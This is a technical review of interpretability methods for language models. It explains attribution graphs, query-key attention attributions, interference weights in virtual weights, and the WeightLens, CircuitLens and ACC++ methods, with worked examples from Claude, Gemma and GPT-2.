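Lindsey and colleagues built their graph for the Dallas prompt with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning such a graph typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues then labelled the features and grouped related ones by hand into "supernodes", such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

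The simplified graph has a second branch besides the two-step route from "Dallas" through "Texas" and the shortcut. "Capital" promotes "say a capital", and both "say a capital" and "Texas" promote "say Austin".

The labels alone show that features for all five ideas were active, which fits several mechanisms. The model might have gone straight from Dallas to Austin, a pairing that is surely common in its training data, while "Texas" was active but had no effect on the answer. Or "Texas" might have depended on the word "capital" as well as on "Dallas". The edges are testable claims about whether "Texas" contributed to the answer and whether "capital" contributed to "Texas".

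Lindsey and colleagues did so by inhibiting one group at a time in the original model, setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. These intermediate measurements, like those that separated the two small networks, support the two separate branches.

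Exchanging "Texas" for "California" changed Claude's answer to Sacramento, which could not have happened if the "Texas" feature were an association that nothing used. Hanna and colleagues repeated this exchange in Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their values on a matching prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. Finding a similar intermediate step in a second model makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Claude, but an intervention this strong does not show how much "Texas" contributes at its normal level.

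The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is harder to test. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens both the shortcut and the two-step route through "Texas", so either could cause the fall in "say Austin". Separating them would require inhibiting "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its original value, then checking whether "say Austin" still falls.

The interventions are also not a fully independent test of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues clamp activations up to a chosen layer, which prevents knock-on effects before that point. Direct effects on features in those layers are therefore guaranteed to match the graph and can't help confirm it. For this reason, they regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence. They did fix the labels and groupings before measuring any effects. However, the Dallas prompt is one of the successes, and they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight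 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The edges don't account for everything that the graph adds to a list of labels. Some of its value comes from selecting the few active features that matter, and ablating features one at a time could do part of that. It is also hard to separate what the edges add from what the labels add, because some labels in a finished graph already contain information from the edges. Ameisen and colleagues note that features in the middle layers are hard to label, and that they sometimes look at a feature's connections to decide what to call it.

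A graph can still miss the decisive step. By default it shows only active features, so it omits features whose suppression mattered. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing that prompt with one about the invented "Michael Batkin". Tracing also stops at nodes for the transcoder's errors, because they have no incoming edges. In one graph for a malware request disguised by scrambled spelling, almost all of the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to its source.

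### Why a head attended where it did

Frozen attention causes a more systematic gap. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the answer. These edges are correct but almost useless, because they don't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the interesting question. The researchers concede that this omission makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

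Several of the same researchers addressed the problem four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the *attention score*, the number that a head computes for each token it might attend to. The score combines the residual stream at two tokens: the *query*, where the head collects information, and the *key*, where the information might come from. Writing each stream as a sum of features splits the score into pairs:

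$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z_j\,(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two streams, $i$ runs over the features active at the query, $j$ runs over those active at the key, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their decoder vectors. Each term is a *query-key attribution*. If one feature is active at 2, the other at 3, and the fixed product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. As with the transcoder edge, the activations depend on the text and the fixed product does not, but here both features must be active for the term to contribute.

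Ge and colleagues had already used this decomposition on GPT-2 small. In a text that mentioned "WebM" twice, they asked why a head at the second "Web" attended to the first "M", which let the model predict "M" again. The feature pairs that contributed most to this attention combined a "Web" feature at the query with a feature at the key for tokens that follow "Web". Franco and colleagues address much the same question with their signals, which don't require a trained dictionary.

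Explaining a head's attention is useful only if one knows what the head was carrying. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate *head loadings*, which divide each edge among the heads that carried it:

$$\text{loading}_h = z_s\,z_t\,(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s)\,\alpha_h$$

The matrices $O_h$ and $V_h$ make up the head's OV matrix. The number of routes through chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so this calculation is impractical for transcoder features that are far apart. Kamath and colleagues instead trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. This makes it practical to explain attention, but edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

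In the "Aunt Sally" case, the heads that carried "Sally" forward were responding partly to a feature at the key position for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers suppressed only this feature's effect on the attention scores of selected heads, about 3% to 10% of the total. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers needed so many heads because others compensated by beginning to attend to "Sally". When they froze the remaining attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

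The method is more informative when the labels on two features do not explain why one promotes the other. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked in French for the opposite of "petit", it answers "grand", and the earlier graph contained edges from features for "small" to features for "large". The query-key attributions showed that the heads carrying these edges were responding to features for "opposite" at the query. Inhibiting those features led the model to predict synonyms of "petit" instead. The connection from "small" to "large" therefore depends on the "opposite" features, and a graph of pairwise edges with frozen attention does not show that dependence.

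A query-key attribution explains a token's attention score, but not how much attention the token gets. The head converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, so the same score can produce very different shares depending on the other tokens' scores. If there are two tokens and both score 4, each gets half of the attention. If the second scores 0 instead, the first gets about 98%. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. Many models also adjust the scores according to the tokens' positions, which the features may not capture.

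In one example, the model answers yes to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no when "red" replaces "yellow". Tracing back from the "yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from the "no" to one for discordant statements. Both received strong input from features on the word "banana". These banana features varied somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different results.

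The heads carrying the edges clearly differed. One set of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. Banana–yellow pairs raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, and banana–red pairs did the reverse. On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature, changing only the query-side input to these heads. Attention moved from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no.

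Correct labels for the "banana", "yellow" and "red" features would not reveal this mechanism, and neither would the original attribution graph, because it adds all the heads together. But someone who knew which features were active at both tokens, their vectors, and each head's QK matrix could calculate most of the scores that determine which heads carry the edge. In this case, the edges add a lot to the labels but much less to the feature activations, feature vectors and model weights combined.

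## Can the edges be read from the features' own weights?

There is a simple argument that edges add nothing to features. The virtual weight between two transcoder features depends only on their vectors, so anyone who has the vectors of all the features can calculate all the virtual weights without running a single prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues simply add up the source's decoder vectors for the layers between source and target:

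$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Routes through attention heads also require the heads' OV and QK matrices, which are fixed too. The activations and attention patterns come from running the model.

If a "feature description" means the vectors together with the model's matrices, the edges can be calculated from it, so they are redundant by the first test. But anyone who has all of the model's weights can also calculate its answer to every prompt, and that doesn't make explanations of those answers redundant. It is more useful to ask whether a researcher could pick out the connections that matter by looking at the features' labels or vectors.

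### Two features for the same word

Labels are not enough to determine the edges, because features with similar labels can have different inputs. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes two transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, that both respond to forms of the word "all" and have labels that mention it. In an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature received 60.67 from the starting vector of the token "all" and no more than 8.39 from anything else. The layer-20 feature received 8.91 from the token and 8.03 from the layer-18 feature.

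The vectors are a better guide, since the virtual weight from the layer-18 feature to the layer-20 feature is extremely large. But they also suggest meaningless connections. When the researchers multiplied the layer-20 feature's encoder vector by every token's starting vector, the strongest matches were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature.

### Interference weights

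We would expect superposition to produce these spurious connections. Suppose a model only has to copy the values of three features to a later layer, and their directions lie at 120° to each other, as in the earlier example. The intended weight from the first feature to the second is 0, but the virtual weight is −0.5. This *interference weight* would appear even if a researcher had found the three directions perfectly.

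Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a larger version of this copying task. Their network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\,x + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The 100 features shared 20 dimensions, and each was active 2% of the time. The matrix $U = W^{\top}W$ holds the 10,000 virtual weights from every feature to every feature, including itself, although $W$ contains only 2,000 numbers. Copying requires just the 100 weights on the diagonal of $U$, which connect each feature to itself.

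The researchers trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two. The copying weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the copying weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still differed.

In this first network, the real weights stand out by their size, but that is not true in general. In a harder version, 128 features shared 16 dimensions, and the network had to approximate a more complicated set of connections than copying. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. The researchers designed this version to match an overlap seen earlier in a real one-layer language model. They describe the whole note as very preliminary.

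They offer two definitions of interference. The first compares the observed weights with the ideal weights that the network would have if it could set every connection between features separately:

$$U_{\text{observed}} = U_{\text{ideal}} + U_{\text{interference}}$$

Under this definition, a single weight can be partly real. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2. The second definition classifies each weight as a whole. A weight is real if ablating it raises the *loss*, the training penalty for wrong predictions, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

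Applying either definition to every weight in a large model would take too much computation. A dictionary of 30 million features, like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has hundreds of trillions of pairs. The first definition would require training a separate weight for each pair, and the second would require testing each one.

Interference weights are still part of the model. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights in most alignment work, but they are not fully convinced. A weight that does nothing on ordinary text might matter on a kind of text nobody has sampled.

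### Using activity to filter the weights

An easier approach is to check whether the two features are ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from their 18-layer model and recorded their activity over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active on the same token. The researchers say this suggests interference but does not prove it, because the sample might have missed the texts where those weights matter. Negative weights are even harder to judge, because a source that reliably turns its target off will never be active at the same time as the target, even though the connection works.

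They used two formulas to combine the virtual weights with data on activity. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is the average contribution that the source makes directly through the residual stream, counting only tokens where the target is active. *Target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

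$$\text{ERA}_{s \to t} = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_s\,\mathbf{1}(z_t > 0)\big], \qquad \text{TWERA}_{s \to t} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s\,z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(z_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose that out of 1,000 tokens, the target has activation 2 on 20 of them, and the source has activation 4 on 10 of those 20. With a virtual weight of 0.5, the ERA is 0.5 × 40/1000 = 0.02, and the TWERA is 0.5 × 0.08/0.04 = 1. If the source and target are never active on the same token, both values are zero, however large the virtual weight.

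Many of the largest virtual weights for a "Say a game name" feature connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. When the researchers ranked the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top ones made sense, and the sensible ones from the first list, such as the connection to an Ultimate frisbee feature, stayed near the top.

However, besides removing interference, TWERA may rank a connection highly mainly because its two features tend to occur together, and the vectors alone don't contain that information. In the example above, a source with a virtual weight of only 0.05 would score 2 if it were active at 40 whenever the target was active, which puts it ahead of the source with a weight of 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues found many such connections with tiny virtual weights and high TWERA values. They also note that the measure handles inhibition poorly.

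Virtual weights can sometimes be interpreted without reweighting if the analysis is limited to a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 prompts such as "calc: 36+59=" and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. This is the best evidence that edges can be read from vectors, but the researchers first had to run the model to learn which features to include.

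### A small model with every weight written out

These studies left open whether a trained language model contains weights that demonstrably do harm. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It never rescales the stream, so each route through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

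The model's simplicity also removes most doubts about whether the researchers have the right features. The input units are tokens and positions, and the output units are the logits of possible next tokens. Only the MLP layer needs a transcoder, which also has 4,096 features. The researchers calculated every virtual weight between these units, including those that pass through the four attention heads and those that determine where the heads attend. This produced about 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model. All of them follow from the original parameters and the roughly 2 million in the transcoder, so they add no information.

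To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection doesn't depend on a transcoder, so poorly chosen features can't explain its large weight.

To find out which weights matter, the researchers measured two quantities. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let $a$ be the list of contributions that the weight makes to every logit on a given token, and $p$ the model's output probabilities. Then

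$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weight that leads directly to a single logit $j$ from a source with activation $s$, it reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Suppose $s$ is always 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of about 0.031, over 150 times as much. The larger weight hardly matters because other parts of the model have already made its token very unlikely.

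*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when someone ablates the weight. It follows the second definition of interference, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight leading to a single logit, it is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j = \text{next token})\big]$$

For "IN" and "utions", the second term is always zero because "utions" is never the next token. The first term is negative whenever a positive weight is in use, so this weight can only do harm. The harm is small because the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second.

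Training leaves the harmful weight in place because it cannot change that weight alone. The weight is the product of one vector for "IN" and one for "utions", each with 256 numbers. Any change to the "IN" vector also alters its direct connections to other possible next tokens, including useful ones.

The size of a virtual weight is sometimes a useful guide. One feature for Chinese text has its largest virtual weights towards Chinese punctuation and the byte codes of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights towards Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved the connections to Arabic script down, though some harmful connections remained at the top.

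A sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model showed a similar pattern. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and the moderately effective ones were some helpful and some harmful. The most effective were all helpful, and in each family of weights the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. A researcher can therefore trust the very top of the ranking, but not the middle.

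### What activates the newline feature

Another feature in this model is strongly active only on newline tokens, which mark the end of a line. Its 50 strongest activations all come from blocks of repeated declarations in code. One would naturally guess from the label that the newline token itself has a large positive weight to the feature.

The newline's weight is one of many weak positive ones, and other whitespace tokens have the feature's strongest negative weights. Turner, Wu and Batson found that the feature does not depend on where a token stands, even though its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The remainder is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input that the feature needs to become active.

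Attention to earlier code tokens, such as "public" and ");", supplies the input that activates the feature. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights on the direct path, so they need much more of it to activate the feature. Suppose the threshold is 1 and attention supplies 1.2 to both a newline and a tab. If the direct path adds 0.05 for the newline and subtracts 0.8 for the tab, their totals are 1.25 and 0.4, so only the newline activates the feature.

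The weights needed for this explanation were available from the start, but neither the label nor the largest weights suggested it. Ranking by effectiveness revealed the negative whitespace weights and the small newline weight. The researchers then had to examine how much input came from attention on real text. In practice, the edges were informative about this feature, even though someone could in principle have computed them from its vectors.

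### How many weights remain

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a list short enough to read. Turner, Wu and Batson tested this by removing the weights with the lowest effectiveness first and measuring the loss on new text, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. These are small increases for a model with a loss of 3.38, when guessing uniformly among the tokens would give 8.32. Removing weights in order of raw size instead raised the loss far more. However, 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million. When they kept only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance was much worse.

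A better measure of importance might allow more pruning, so the researchers also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Just over half of the weights that had an effect were therefore positive, but chance would produce about half if their true effects were zero. Stronger evidence comes from the tens of percent of weights whose helpful effects the researchers could distinguish from zero. In the sample, the helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones.

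The researchers estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. That 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimates add up the effects of single weights, and removing many at once may have a different effect.

The researchers conclude that a better ranking of these weights is unlikely to give a short, readable account, and that the model needs a better *basis*, meaning a different choice of units. For example, if each of 50 French word endings makes each of 50 French word beginnings more likely, a map from token to token needs 2,500 weights, but a map that passes through a single "French" unit needs only 100. The researchers also say that their transcoder could be improved, since some of its features mix several meanings.

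That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one very small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped. The researchers have not shown that a better basis exists, but they make a convincing case that removing interference will not be enough with the current units. Other researchers are training models and transcoders to use few connections from the start.

### From connections back to a description

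The derivation can also run in the opposite direction, from a feature's connections to a description of the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this with a method called WeightLens, which needs neither a large collection of text nor a language model to write the labels. It works through a transcoder's layers in order:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the starting vectors of all tokens and keeps the outliers, which become candidate input tokens. It also projects the decoder vector onto the output vocabulary to find tokens that the feature promotes. An outlier here must lie at least 4 standard deviations from the average for GPT-2, or 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
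2. It looks for earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one, using a threshold of 3 standard deviations. The tokens that describe those features become candidates too.
3. It runs each candidate through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the feature. It then merges different forms of the same word. The promoted tokens are an optional addition, because this check cannot confirm them.

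The researchers compared the results with Neuronpedia's labels and with those of MaxAct*, a method that writes labels from strongly activating texts. They used about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B. All four scores have a maximum of 1, and the table gives the averages over the ten layers tested:

| Score | What it measures | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new text written from the description activates the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
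| Responsiveness | Whether the feature is more active on existing text that fits the description | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | Whether the feature is active only on text that fits | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature changes how often the concept appears in the output | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens scored distinctly higher on clarity and lower on purity. From a list of tokens, a writer knows exactly what to include, but the list omits other things that activate the feature. The comparison mainly concerns features tied to particular tokens, because WeightLens has no description to score if none of its candidates passes the check. Faithfulness was very low for every method, as steering one transcoder feature rarely has much effect. The researchers attribute the low scores partly to the model's redundancy.

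The method works for token-based features because a token's starting vector is the same in every text. If that vector activates the feature directly, as it does for the layer-18 "all" feature, the connection is visible in the weights. If the vector acts through an earlier feature, as it partly does in layer 20, WeightLens can reuse that feature's description. The check then removes matches like "Penh".

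Features that depend on context are different, because they get much of their input from other tokens through attention. One layer-3 feature, which Neuronpedia labels as Python code using the plotting library matplotlib, receives a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer-3 feature on its own, so WeightLens discards both. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but has nothing to do with plotting. WeightLens would probably also fail on the newline feature in the one-layer model, since a newline on its own lacks the surrounding code. The same researchers offer a second method, CircuitLens, for context-dependent features.

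WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, token-based features were less common in the middle layers. At layer 12 of Gemma, most features responded to very specific patterns in context. The features that WeightLens could not describe also had poor Neuronpedia labels, so some of them may be hard to describe by any method.

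## Is the same feature or attention head used in different ways on different inputs?

A context-dependent feature gets input from other tokens, and one attention head might activate it on one text while a different head does so on another. If such differences recur, the feature has several usage modes, which a description of its role leaves out. An attention head can also have several usage modes, since it may attend to the correct token for different reasons on different prompts.

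### Grouping a feature's activations by cause

Golimblevskaia and colleagues designed CircuitLens to find these recurring causes. It analyses one transcoder feature at a time:

1. It samples 100 texts that activate the feature from a collection of 24 million tokens. The sample covers the whole range of activation strengths, because the strongest activations often come from a single pattern.
2. For each text, it calculates how much each earlier feature contributed to the activation, and how much each attention head contributed from each earlier token. It keeps the large contributions, which gives each text a short list of causes.
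3. It discards causes that appear in only a few of the texts.
4. It compares every pair of lists by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of causes they share divided by the number of different causes in the two lists together. Two lists of six causes that share four have a similarity of 4/8, or 0.5.
5. A clustering algorithm groups texts with similar causes and leaves the others as outliers.
6. A language model describes each cluster, then merges the descriptions into one. It receives only the tokens that activated the feature or contributed strongly through attention, along with any later tokens that the feature helped to produce.

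For one layer-21 feature in Gemma-2-2B, this procedure separated three patterns. In the first, the feature is active in anatomical texts on ordinary words such as "and", "our" and "the", from which its function is hard to infer. Earlier features for arms and for joint and bone disease help activate it, and it helps the model produce the names of body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in". In the second, features for dashes and for expressions such as "first-in-first-out" activate it. In the third, many medical features activate it, along with features for abbreviations and for "@" or "at". Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that a label based on a feature's strongest activations would almost always describe only the dominant pattern.

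The average number of clusters per feature was 1.05 in layer 0, where most features respond to particular tokens. It was 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

Information about causes can also improve descriptions. When CircuitLens used the same 2.3 billion tokens as MaxAct*, the method based on strongly activating texts, its average clarity over ten layers was 0.62, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct*. Purity was about the same for both (0.64 and 0.62). With its own 24 million tokens, CircuitLens matched the clarity of MaxAct*, but its purity fell to 0.45. The improvement on the larger dataset may not come from the clustering, because CircuitLens also hides irrelevant tokens and adds information about the output, and either of these could make a feature easier to describe.

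### Several uses or several features?

A feature with one meaning can still be split into several clusters. Another feature in the same study responds to color words, mostly in descriptions of clothing and objects. A loose clustering setting puts all its texts in one group. The stricter setting that the researchers normally use puts white clothes in one cluster and green or black containers in another, and leaves white flowers and a grey mouse as outliers. Yet all of these texts share earlier features for colors and materials. The researchers consider the single group clearer here and note that their usual setting often splits a feature with only one meaning, so the average of 4.5 clusters in layer 7 is not a count of meanings.

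The layer-21 feature is a better candidate for splitting, because bone disease and dashes have no obvious connection. Its clusters share a few causes, but these are hard-to-interpret features that are active on most inputs. They also appear among the causes of the color feature, so they are weak evidence of a common meaning. Training a larger dictionary would show whether bone disease and dashes then get separate features. If they do, the apparent usage modes came from a dictionary that was too coarse.

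What activates a feature can also vary without affecting the rest of the model. A transcoder feature adds the same direction to the residual stream whatever activated it. If its activation is 3 on two texts, it makes the same contribution on both, and any difference in how later layers use that contribution must come from something else in the texts.

The banana example from Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the same features can be used in different ways. Features on the word "banana" fed one set of heads when the sentence ended in "yellow" and another set when it ended in "red". A finer dictionary could not remove this difference by splitting the banana features by color. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so activity at "banana" cannot depend on the color that follows. The banana features therefore have more than one usage mode, although the features for "yellow" and "red"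 help determine which mode applies.

### How ACC++ explains a head's attention

Different uses of the same component may be easier to find in attention heads, because a head is large and could do several jobs. Franco and colleagues developed ACC++, a method for finding the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. One example is head (9,9) of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) attending from the end of a prompt to a name.

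ACC++ first splits the head's QK matrix into simple parts using singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_q \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_k)$$

Each part pairs a direction $u_r$ at the query token with a direction $v_r$ at the key token, and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the pair. The directions $u_r$ and $v_r$ are called the head's *singular directions*, and a head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs. If the query measures 2 along $u_r$, the key measures 3 along $v_r$, and $\sigma_r$ is 0.5, then the pair adds 3 to the score. It also adds 3 if the measurements are −2 and −3, so a single pair can respond to two opposite patterns.

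The vector at the query token is the sum of everything earlier components have written there. ACC++ treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. A candidate from a component with output $o_c$ adds $\sigma_r\,(o_c \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_j)$ to the score of token $j$. For head (9,9), the 117 earlier heads and MLP layers and the token's starting vector give about 7,500 candidates on the query side alone.

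The next step ranks the candidates by their effect on the chosen token's share of the attention. A candidate that adds 2 to every token's score has no effect on the shares, while one that adds 2 only to the chosen token increases its share. Let $C_{ij}$ be the amount that candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $j$, and let $s$ be the chosen token. The ranking uses a technique called integrated gradients, which adds up a candidate's effect as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values:

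$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the attention on token $j$ when every score is at a fraction $t$ of its actual value. The bracket is the amount the candidate adds to the chosen token's score minus the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens' scores. This accounts for competition between tokens, which the query-key attributions of Kamath and colleagues do not do automatically.

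Finally, ACC++ removes candidates from the top of the ranking until the attention on the chosen token falls below a threshold of $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. With $k = 2.5$ and 20 tokens, the threshold is 0.125, or 2.5 times an equal share. The removed candidates are the signals. A separate search finds signals on the key side by removing each candidate from all the competing tokens at once.

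To build a circuit for a whole prompt, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It finds the signals behind each head's attention, then moves back to the heads that wrote those signals and repeats the search. Tracing a prompt requires only one run of the model. It took 5 to 10 seconds for GPT-2 small on ordinary processors and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on a graphics card, so tracing thousands of prompts is practical.

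In the Dallas example, ACC++ helps explain why a head attended to "Dallas", which an attribution graph doesn't show. Franco and colleagues report that in Gemma-2 2B, MLP layer 17 writes a signal at the final token "is" that causes head (18,5) to attend to a token with geographic associations. The head then moves information about "Austin" from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. But ACC++ cannot trace backwards through an MLP layer, so it doesn't show why layer 17 wrote that signal.

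### How reliable are the signals?

An earlier version of the method chose components and directions separately, which produced much larger circuits. For the indirect-object task described below, ACC++ reduced the average circuit from 7,086 edges to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. In the smaller circuits, removing a head's signals still lowers its attention below the threshold. Ablating these signals also changed the models' performance on the task, much more than ablating random signals did.

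The threshold is a rule of thumb. Franco and colleagues chose $k$ by looking for the point where attention changes from evenly spread to unusually concentrated, which was between 1.5 and 2.5 in their data. Lower values of $k$ produce larger circuits. The method also stops as soon as the attention falls far enough, so it may leave out other signals that supported the same attention.

The researchers labelled the signals by adapting the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. They found pairs of tokens in ordinary text that strongly matched each signal, had a language model propose a label, and asked a second model whether the label fitted 20 of these examples and 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the label significantly more often on the matching examples than on the random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals were interpretable, compared with 50%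 in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, all from 100 prompts for the indirect-object task.

A label can pass this test and still be imprecise. In Gemma, the labels had a median recall of 0.80 and a median accuracy of 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. This suggests that the judge typically accepted a label on about 80% of matching examples but also on about 60% of random ones. Median accuracy was higher in GPT-2 small, at 0.70, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in the earlier work. The researchers call the labels suggestive rather than conclusive because the labels depend on a language model as judge.

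### One head, two name orders

The indirect-object task is a common test case in circuit research. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", a model should answer "Mary". The recipient can also be named second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is "Kelly". Researchers call the first order ABBA and the second BABA, where A is the person who receives the object.

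Head (9,9) of GPT-2 small is one of several *name movers*, which copy the correct name to the end of the prompt. It does this for both orders of the names in the prompt. To test whether it does so in the same way, Franco and colleagues selected the most typical circuit for each order, added up the signals the head received in each, and compared the totals. The cosine similarity was negative for the query-side signals and near zero for the key-side signals.

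These results do not depend on any labels, and they indicate more than a change of sign. Reversing the signs of both singular directions would leave the score unchanged, but if the head had done only that, the key-side similarity would have been negative too.

The labels suggest that head (9,9) attends to "Kelly" in the BABA prompt because two signals match. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head (8,6) writes a matching signal at the final "to". A signal for the second item would not work for ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first. On those prompts, head (9,9) seems to respond to more general signals about structure, such as one for tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

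A researcher who knew a name mover's role and read the BABA prompt could predict that the head would attend to "Kelly", but not that it would do so because "Kelly" came second in a pair. A change to the model that disrupted the signal for the second item should harm performance on BABA prompts more than on ABBA prompts, even though the same head copies the name in both.

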